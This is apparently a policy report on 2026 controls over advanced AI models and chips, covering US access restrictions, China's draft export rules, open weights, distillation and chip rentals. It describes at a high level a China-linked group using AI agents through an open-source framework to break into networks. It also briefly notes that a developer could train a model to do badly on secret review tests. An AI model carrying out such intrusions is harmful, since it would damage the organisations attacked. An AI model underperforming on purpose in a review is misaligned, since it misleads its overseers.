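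### What the directive meant for allies and companies

The directive applied the same licence requirement to allies and adversaries. A Canadian hospital needed a licence, as did a Russian intelligence agency and Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Axios reported that losing the models stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, but gave no figures.

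The partial clearance helped American defenders first. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for Project Glasswing's international partners. Allied organisations that had planned their security work around Mythos 5 had to wait for a decision they had no formal role in making.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the episode showed the danger of relying on American models. The warning is well founded for any model that runs on its developer's servers, because a foreign customer has no copy and can lose access suddenly. The US government wants its allies to adopt American AI rather than Chinese AI, and Ferren argues that they won't if they can lose access without warning. The Council on Foreign Relations article also blames Anthropic, which had apologised on 11 June for secretly limiting Fable 5's answers to users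 it suspected of trying to copy the model.

Companies faced a more immediate problem, especially if they had built Fable 5 into their products. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find and redirect every tool that called the models, and to check which foreign employees or contractors could reach those tools. Spencer Fane recommended signing contracts that specify who pays when a government order makes a model unavailable, and choosing suppliers that can switch to another model. A second supplier protects a foreign company from an order against one developer, but helps much less against a general change in US policy if both suppliers are American.

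### A federal programme for defenders

Shortly before the directive, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt had proposed a different role for the government in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. They want it to help defenders obtain and use models. They think Project Glasswing and OpenAI's trusted access programme are valuable but don't involve federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure enough.

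Their first proposal is a task force led by the White House's cyber and national security offices. It would work out which public systems most need advanced models, drawing on intelligence that developers don't have. The government would then negotiate agreements with developers to guarantee access for selected agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators. The agreements would cover current and future models and include help protecting the weights from theft.

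They also want agencies to use AI to repair software that the government wrote or commissioned. Commercial partners aren't responsible for that code, so nobody else is likely to fix it. A third set of measures would fund tools and standards for using access to improve security. For example, agencies would test automated systems that stage mock attacks on federal networks.

The programme would also include cheaper models, because Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller ones. For hospitals and utilities that cannot shut down their systems to install every patch, national laboratories and developers would build tools to recommend other protections until a patch is possible. This would help with the slow patching that limited the company programmes.

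The proposal has a practical advantage over the directive because its users would be known organisations under signed agreements, whom a developer could keep serving while it restricted the public version. The proposal also gives officials a way to favour defenders without stretching export law. But it would have given them no guidance on handling a jailbreak in a model that anyone could buy. It also would not have protected allied defenders, since its agreements would cover American agencies and infrastructure. The government would still need a fair way to decide when a public release is too dangerous.

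### The vetting framework after August

The June order was supposed to lead to such a process. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials planned to discuss it with industry on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

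In September, a coalition from the left and right called for the review framework to be published. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Keeping the test questions secret is easy to justify, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules about which models are covered, how long a review takes or how a company can challenge the result. A large laboratory can ask officials about those rules in private, while a small one may not know that its model qualifies.

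The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. It was unclear which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. That uncertainty matters for bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute, which depend on early access to test new models.

By then, the government routinely took part in selecting some users, as in the joint review of applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access. On 3 December, officials met the leading AI companies and announced deadlines for the separate voluntary accord of September, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

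## China's draft export controls and the spread of open weights

American limits on access work only while attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so an attacker whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can wait for a Chinese model of similar strength and download it. In October 2026, China's government proposed to license exports of its most advanced models and to ban exports of some AI hacking tools. If these rules slow the publication of weights, the American limits will stay useful for longer.

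### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of access, because users run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see their requests or recall the copies. The licence may forbid attacks, but it deters only people who worry about being sued.

Hardware is the main obstacle left. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes of memory, which requires 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few criminals own that much equipment, but they can rent it. A hosting company can also run an open model and sell access to it under looser rules than the model's developer would set.

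Once an open model matches a restricted one, access checks on the restricted model mostly burden honest users. A restriction is therefore useful for roughly as long as open models take to catch up.

### How many months a restriction buys

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier depend on what they compare. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In May, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, had estimated a gap of about four months in general ability. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), CAISI found that GLM-5.3 had the strongest cyber capability of the open-weight models it evaluated and was about four months behind the US frontier.

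Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 completed an exploit from start to finish in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. Neither test measures long attacks on a whole network. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after its release, which was about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

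Those 20 weeks were the adaptation buffer for that skill, and defenders shared it very unequally. Project Glasswing's first partners had all 20 weeks. The organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June had about 12. Independent researchers who first qualified under Anthropic's rules of 6 October did not get access until more than five weeks after anyone could download GLM-5.3.

A defender also has to finish patching before the buffer ends. Suppose a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in week 4 and the maintainers publish a patch after the customary 90 days, in week 17. A user who needs three months to install it, as many of the firms surveyed for ENISA do, is safe in week 30, ten weeks after the open model appeared. With a buffer of seven months, they would finish just in time. Cutting the installation time from thirteen weeks to three would help this user as much as ten more weeks of restriction,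 and it doesn't depend on what Z.ai does.

Each new capability starts a new buffer before open models catch up. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open model will match the September 2026 cyber abilities of OpenAI's Astra between January and April 2027. This estimate extrapolates from a short record, and limits on China's chip supply could change the gap.

### What Announcement 48 would control

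On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) lists six of these as banned and 17 as requiring a licence. The rest concern solar power and biomedicine, and the draft would ban the export of gain-of-function techniques, which modify a pathogen to give it new abilities.

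The table lists the main AI entries as described in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Akin. Many of the entries also have technical thresholds.

| Subject | Export banned | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tools | AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |
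| Training data | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on China's "important data" |
| Agents | High-performance agents used in the same sensitive systems | Agents that plan tasks, use tools or work in groups |
| Large models | None | Weights, source code and architecture of models that meet one of three tests |
| Hardware | None | Some AI and memory chip designs, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips |

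The draft's cyber entries ban the export of AI for writing malicious code but require only a licence for AI that finds flaws. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says the rule for finding flaws is lighter because that work serves defence as well as attack. This distinction works for a specialised product, but it is less clear where a general model belongs if it can both find a flaw and write the exploit. The firm thinks officials may look at whether a system is mainly meant for use against sensitive targets, which would keep most general models out of the banned group. Developers can't be sure of that yet, which gives them a reason to reduce a model's attack skills before release.

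A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests.

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on some measure at the time of export.

No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first test's threshold of 10^26 training operations, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The largest had used about a fifth of that compute. The threshold comes from American rules, and Chinese models fall below it partly because many are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their network for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, but its name indicates that only 95 billion are active at a time. It would reach 10^26 operations after about 175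 trillion tokens of training text, compared with about 7 trillion if all its parameters were active.

The size test catches such models. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. But a laboratory could choose to build a model just under the limit. Size is also a poor guide to danger. The test would have missed GLM-5.3, because none of Z.ai's models exceeds 2 trillion parameters.

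The top-ten test might have applied to it. The test covers overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and how often people use the model. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and published rankings often disagree, so officials would have a good deal of discretion, and a place in one narrow ranking might be enough to bring a model under the controls. A mediocre but popular model could also qualify. Because the test applies at the time of export, a model's status can change as rivals overtake it.

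The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on "important data". Both law firms treat the data rule as a separate entry, and under that reading the controls would cover many more models.

### Why interface access stays free

A foreign customer could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface without anyone needing a licence. The Commerce Ministry told reporters that the need for a licence depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The Chinese news site IT之家 reprinted the ministry's answers in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that an interface customer receives outputs, while a customer who receives the weights can run the model independently.

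The US Commerce Department took the opposite view in June, when it required a licence for foreigners to use Anthropic's hosted models. Beijing's distinction between exporting model files and hosting models for foreigners is easier to apply, since a company knows when it sends a file abroad but often doesn't know its users' nationality. The distinction also makes some sense for preventing misuse, because the provider of a hosted model can monitor users and cut them off, though the draft's export rule doesn't require this. The ministry's exemption for hosted access applies to restricted large models, and its answers didn't extend the exemption to the banned tools for writing malicious code.

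Under the draft, a company that installs a restricted model in a foreign data centre would be exporting it, even if the company owns the data centre. In that case, the ministry offers an automatic licence because it considers the risk fairly controllable. Small versions that run on a phone or laptop would be exempt, although the draft doesn't define exactly how small they must be.

### How the draft treats open-source releases

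Technology already in the public domain falls outside the AI controls. The ministry promises automatic licences for new open-source releases of restricted technology, so a company can export almost as soon as it files the paperwork.

This treatment of open weights makes the draft a weaker barrier to misuse. A company may need a full licence to send weights to one foreign bank, yet get an automatic licence to release the same weights to everyone, including criminals. The draft could even speed up some releases. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final, since anything already public stays exempt.

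Exporters have had to register since 16 October. A company must register when it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. This includes deals that had begun but not finished. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The ministry says it wants to use registration, which isn't a licence, to learn about demand for exports and guard against risks.

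The registration form also asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. State media reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The six-day turnaround was fast, and state media had good reason to pick successful cases, but registration clearly did not block all open-weight releases.

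### After the consultation

The ministries stopped taking comments on 15 November. On 3 December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal. Companies therefore had to register exports under a list that could still change.

Ding and Anderson report that by mid-November, Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. This was a notable change, because Qwen had been among the most downloaded families of open models. They link both this decision and the reduced attack skills of other new Chinese models to the draft. The timing fits, but the draft didn't require Alibaba to withhold the weights, and the company could probably have published them with an automatic licence. It also had commercial reasons to keep them. In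 September, it had announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which are expensive to build, and customers who can't download a model have to pay Alibaba to use it.

One closed model does not establish a trend, and Moonshot still planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after launching the model, having first carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. This gave some defenders a little time to prepare, but most need much longer than two weeks to patch.

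### Safety, property or leverage

The Commerce Ministry's stated reason for the draft controls is safety. It warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities", in Bloomberg's translation, could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. The bans on malicious code tools and gain-of-function techniques fit that reason well. The rest of the AI list fits it less well. Chip designs and methods for linking 10,000 chips are of little use to a criminal gang, and a government mainly worried about misuse would be unlikely to promise automatic licences for publishing powerful models.

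The large-model, chip and cluster entries look more like an attempt to protect valuable property. A company that publishes weights usually keeps its training code and data-processing methods private, and the draft covers source code and training techniques as well as weights. Automatic licences for open releases would let Chinese companies keep gaining users abroad while the government monitors what they don't publish. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who spoke of preventing the outflow of core technologies. The registration rule on foreign control also follows a recent case in which Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore, and the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review.

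Xi Jinping has linked these two reasons. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, he described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security.

A third reading is that Beijing wants something to bargain with. It added algorithms to the same catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) argues that officials have been looking for new leverage as other countries reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths. The article covers the October measures on solar equipment, tunnelling machines and other goods, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. The ministry denies aiming at any country, but it promised easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

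Open weights are an unusual source of leverage because Beijing can't take back a model that foreigners have already downloaded, though it could threaten to withhold the next one. The vague top-ten test would help it make that threat, since officials could decide case by case which models the test covers. Automatic licences would also help if the ministry were free to stop granting them.

On balance, the text best supports reading the draft as an effort to protect property, with a real but narrow concern about misuse. The bargaining reading explains the discretion in the draft but is hard to test until Beijing refuses somebody a licence. A government that wanted to prevent misuse would have reason to delay dangerous open models, which would lengthen the adaptation buffer for defenders elsewhere. A government protecting property has little reason to delay them while open releases keep bringing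 Chinese companies customers.

### Open weights for defenders and attackers

The main argument for open weights is that they are available to people the American programmes left out. A volunteer who maintains a code library could download GLM-5.3 in August without sending anyone a passport photo or waiting for approval. A company with sensitive code can use the model to examine that code on its own machines. A hospital in Canada or Poland can keep using a downloaded model whatever the US Commerce Department decides, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in one evening in June. As Alibaba's decision shows, the hospital would still depend on a foreign supplier for the next version.

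Cost is another attraction. *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* (Wright, 2026) relays a report that the consulting firm Accenture told many employees to spend no more than $29 a month on Claude. It also describes DeepInfer, an open-source DeepSeek tool for running AI models, which could draw more American businesses towards Chinese open models. News of DeepInfer appeared four days after Announcement 48.

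Attackers like open models for some of the same reasons. In late October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had used DeepSeek and a second commercial model in a spying campaign (*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, 2026). Starting on 17 October, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence, nuclear power and semiconductors.

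The group connected the models to ARTEX, an open-source program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. The agents tried several routes into a network at once and switched when one failed. A person still directed them in Chinese. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports an estimate by CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers that a human enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

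Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reports that the group compromised 140 targets, a figure that combines confirmed break-ins with cases where CrowdStrike had moderate confidence. The company confirmed that the attackers did further work inside the networks of nine organisations, such as installing a backdoor. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but nine confirmed cases in 11 days would be serious even if the larger number is too high.

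The campaign is weaker evidence against open weights than it first appears. Press reports don't make clear whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own computers or used a hosted service. If it used a hosted service, the provider could have noticed and stopped the group, and the published weights made no difference. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* also reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests the framework works with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

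Price may have mattered more. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At Anthropic's price of $25 per million tokens for Mythos Preview, that would have cost $35,000 before discounts. An attacker with more than 200 targets has a strong reason to choose a cheaper model, and open models tend to be cheap because any company can host them.

ARTEX's developer withdrew its openly released code in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition. Google's threat researchers had seen several groups using it since late August, including extortionists. They cautioned that there was no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement.

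The ARTEX attacks were faster than most patching. Microsoft found that another China-linked group using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to the target's cloud systems in under three hours. Restricting Mythos Preview or Astra could not have prevented either campaign, because the attackers didn't need the most capable models.

### Distillation

Distillation spreads a model's abilities even when its developer keeps the weights private. Another laboratory sends the stronger model many questions or tasks and trains its own model on the answers. If the answers include the steps of a solution, the second model can learn the method as well as the result. This can be much cheaper than developing the ability from scratch, because the first developer has already paid for the trial and error.

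On 23 April, the White House science office accused China-based entities of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers pose biggest espionage threat to tech firms, CrowdStrike says* (2026). The accusation doesn't establish how much of China's progress came from distillation. If much of it did, tighter control of American models would widen the gap between American and Chinese models and lengthen the adaptation buffer, but if little of it did, most of the burden of those controls would fall on ordinary customers.

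Distillation can copy only what appears in a model's outputs. If a model refuses to write exploits, a copier has no exploits to train on, and if only 50 known organisations can use the model, outsiders have almost no outputs to copy. This is a further argument for restricting the strongest cyber models, even if none of their users is an attacker.

The protection is incomplete because a lab could distil coding and reasoning abilities from a public model, then build hacking skill on them in its own training. Z.ai said GLM-5.3's cyber abilities improved faster than it expected during post-training. This suggests that a lab with a good general model may not need to copy the hacking skill, though it isn't evidence that Z.ai distilled anything.

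To make distillation harder, developers can limit each account's requests, look for groups of accounts that send similar requests, or hide the model's reasoning. All of these measures can affect honest users with unusual habits, and customers can react badly, as Anthropic's apology in June for secretly limiting Fable 5's answers to suspected copiers shows. Chinese companies that stop publishing weights will face the same problem, because Announcement 48 does not restrict foreign access through an interface. A foreign laboratory could then distil a closed Qwen model much as Chinese laboratories allegedly distilled American ones.

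## The US rule on renting AI chips to Chinese companies

A Chinese laboratory can copy part of an American model's skill through distillation, but it still needs thousands of advanced chips to train a large model of its own. The United States has restricted sales of those chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies responded by renting them in other countries. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office behind the June directive on Anthropic's models, brought in a rule requiring a licence for large rentals. If the rule slows Chinese developers, open-weight models will take longer to catch up with the restricted American ones, and defenders will have more time to patch.

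### Why governments can control computing power

Much of the case for controlling compute comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024). AI developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but data and algorithms can be copied and sent abroad, and people can move. The paper gives four reasons why chips are easier to control. Governments can detect a large cluster of chips, because it fills a data centre and uses a lot of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips, because a buyer can't copy a physical object. Officials can count a customer's chips and use their number and speed to estimate roughly how large a model the customer could train. Finally, few firms make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the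 machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

A government can therefore use chips to learn who can build powerful models, to steer computing capacity towards some users, and to cut off those who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues also warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power. Controls on large clusters will miss small, specialised, dangerous models that need little compute. Regulators also can't tell from a count of chips what the customer is doing with them, and this limit matters a good deal for the new rule.

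### Buying and renting

In October 2023, BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world "for an entity" with headquarters in China. A Chinese company therefore couldn't avoid the controls by buying the chips through a Malaysian subsidiary. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed the requirement in May 2026.

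The Chinese company could still rent the same chips in the same Malaysian data centre if somebody else owned them. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that remote use is not an export, and this advice also covered rented computing capacity, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips.

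80,000 Hours (2026), a careers nonprofit that argues that China's progress depends on American chips, describes a case from 2025. Four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. If each server held eight chips, as is common, they had about 2,400 chips. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so they carried it on hard drives, 15 to a suitcase, and planned to fly home with the finished model. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs a cluster in Norway, and Tencent rents from the American company Oracle.

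In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control the worldwide spread of computing power through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule also controlled the weights of some closed models. It sorted countries into tiers and allowed each customer 26.9 million units of chip power a year without a licence, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips. Cloud companies were supposed to ask whether a customer meant to export a model trained on their machines, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Exporters had 120 days to comply. In May 2025, shortly before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained on the books for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which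 parts still applied.

Meanwhile, BIS (2026) relaxed its policy on sales inside China, announcing in January that it would consider licence applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, instead of refusing them by default. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying the chips, to protect Chinese chipmakers.

### What the rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and replaces it with narrower controls. A recent executive order substitutes "super intelligence" and "SI" for "artificial intelligence" and "AI", so the rule uses the new terms for the same chips and models.

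Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation.

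An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, meaning sites that share work and data as a single system, even if they are connected only digitally. The limit also seems to apply to the total used by all of a centre's restricted customers, so two Chinese companies that each rented 400 H100 chips from one operator would together exceed it.

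The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Norway starts serving Chinese customers above the limit next year, its operator needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American companies operating data centres abroad are not exempt. According to the National Law Review (2026), the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported.

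Suppliers have to learn who their customers' customers are. A company selling servers must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls one of them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

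BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to use them for, because it sees a high risk that somebody will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design their own chips and have a foreign factory make them. Holland & Knight expects this restriction to immediately disrupt Israeli chip designers, who can't qualify for one of the two kinds of approval the rule accepts.

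The rule exempts one use. An operator doesn't need a licence for compute that restricted companies use only for commercial recommender systems, as long as someone reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank or suggest products and content for shoppers and social media users. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

The National Law Review converted the threshold into numbers of common chips:

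| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

To see what these chips could train, start by dividing the TPP by the bit length. At 16 bits, a common choice for training, 12,000,000 TPP comes to 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of this rate. Over 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, they would perform:

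7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

OpenAI hasn't published how many operations it used to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, but Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10^25. The threshold cluster would do about a ninth of that in 90 days and all of it in about 27 months, assuming a single training run without interruptions. Training at 8 bits would double the number of operations the cluster could do in 90 days. The largest Chinese model by October had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Repeating that run in 90 days would take about 6,500 H100s, well above the limit.

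The threshold is therefore low enough to catch anyone training a frontier model in one place. It is less effective against smaller jobs. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators and use them for separate experiments or to answer customers' requests. If it combined the chips for a single run, they might count as linked.

The rule hardly affects anyone who attacks with an existing model. In one of the Vapor Panda intrusions, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens. A model needs roughly two operations per active parameter to process a token, so a model with 95 billion active parameters would need about 2.7 × 10^20 operations for all of them. The threshold cluster could do that in about 15 minutes.

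Cost is not much of an obstacle below the threshold either. One index put the rental price of a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November. At that price, renting 222 of them for 90 days would cost about $3.4 million and provide enough computing power to retrain an open model many times over.

### Headquarters and purpose

The rule sorts customers by where their parent company is headquartered. A Shanghai hospital group training a model to read scans faces the same licence requirement as a Chinese missile designer renting the same number of chips. A German company would not face that requirement, whether it was training the same model or building hacking tools. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Haiti, Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the restricted countries, though few people regard them as rivals in AI.

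A rule based on purpose would be fairer to medical researchers but much harder to enforce. A data centre's operator can see how busy its chips are but often can't see what they are computing, and a customer can switch a cluster from medicine to weapons overnight. An exemption for medical research would also exempt some of what BIS wants to prevent. Its concerns include weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, and the knowledge behind a new drug can help somebody make a pathogen. Recommender systems are an easier case because they do one narrow job.

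BIS reviews applications case by case, so officials can still consider purpose. The hospital group might get its licence, but the operator of its data centre would have to apply and wait, with no guarantee of approval. Many operators will probably find it simpler to drop Chinese customers.

Checking a company's headquarters is easier than checking the nationality of every user, which Anthropic could not do in June, but it can still be difficult. A founder can register a new company in Singapore, and a Chinese investor can control one through intermediaries. BIS tells suppliers to investigate such arrangements, but a supplier in Texas has limited means of finding out who controls a customer's customer in Johor.

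### Existing services and the law

Data centres that already served restricted companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one face restrictions on future exports. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition such a licence would lift. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, one cloud executive complained to the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply while the deadline was approaching.

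BIS also claims that some of these services were already illegal under the 2023 requirement. It says the requirement applied if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power, because the supplier was then exporting chips "for" that company. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the rule's claims about past services contestable. Those claims are hard to reconcile with the advice of 2009 and 2014, and a company that relied on that advice has reason to feel unfairly treated.

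BIS's legal authority for the new control is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January. The bill hasn't become law, so BIS is now using a power that it previously asked Congress to grant. Lawyers found the same weakness in the June directive against Anthropic. The rental rule's legal basis is somewhat stronger because the rule starts from the export of a physical chip and was published with a comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

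### Beijing and the host countries

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of interfering in China's trade with other countries. He also said the rule violated understandings between the two governments, and he promised "necessary measures" in response, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

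The charge of overreach has some merit, since the rule covers Chinese hospitals and universities as well as the army. It is weaker against export controls in general, because China had proposed its own a month earlier. The two governments disagree about remote use. Under China's draft, a foreigner who uses a Chinese model over the internet imports nothing, whereas BIS now treats a Chinese company's use of a foreign data centre as a reason to control the chips inside it.

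The rule threatens a growing industry in the host countries. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. The rule also treats the host countries' companies worse than American ones. A data centre in Malaysia with an American parent company can import chips without a licence, but a Malaysian-owned competitor must apply for one.

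Malaysia has so far moved towards compliance. The week before the rule, its trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia had already begun requiring permits to export AI chips after an earlier American threat, and 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Host governments can inspect buildings that BIS can't enter, so the rule will work much better with their help. According to another National Law Review (2026) article, BIS will consider how well each of the five countries enforces export controls when it reviews licences, which gives them a reason to help.

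### Early signs of an effect

All the evidence so far comes from roughly the first two weeks of the rule, when companies were still reacting to the announcement and existing services could continue, so it is a better guide to what people expect than to what has happened.

The most direct evidence concerns two Chinese laboratories. One is Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that Z.ai missed its plan to release GLM-5.5 in November, but a source blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation. By one forecast, the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

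Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It expects that losing all overseas computing would lengthen the gap between its major releases from the usual six months to 12 or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. It has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, enough to rent nearly 2,400 B300s for a year at $7.19 an hour each, over ten times the threshold. The cancelled deal is better evidence than the forecasts because it is something a company did, although Moonshot has declined to comment on it.

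If the time between Moonshot's releases grew from six months to 12, defenders would have more time to prepare. Suppose a new capability is equally likely to appear at any point in Moonshot's cycle and reaches its users with the next release. The average wait would rise from three months to six. The user described earlier finished patching ten weeks after an open model caught up, so the extra three months would have been enough, provided no other developer released a comparable open model sooner.

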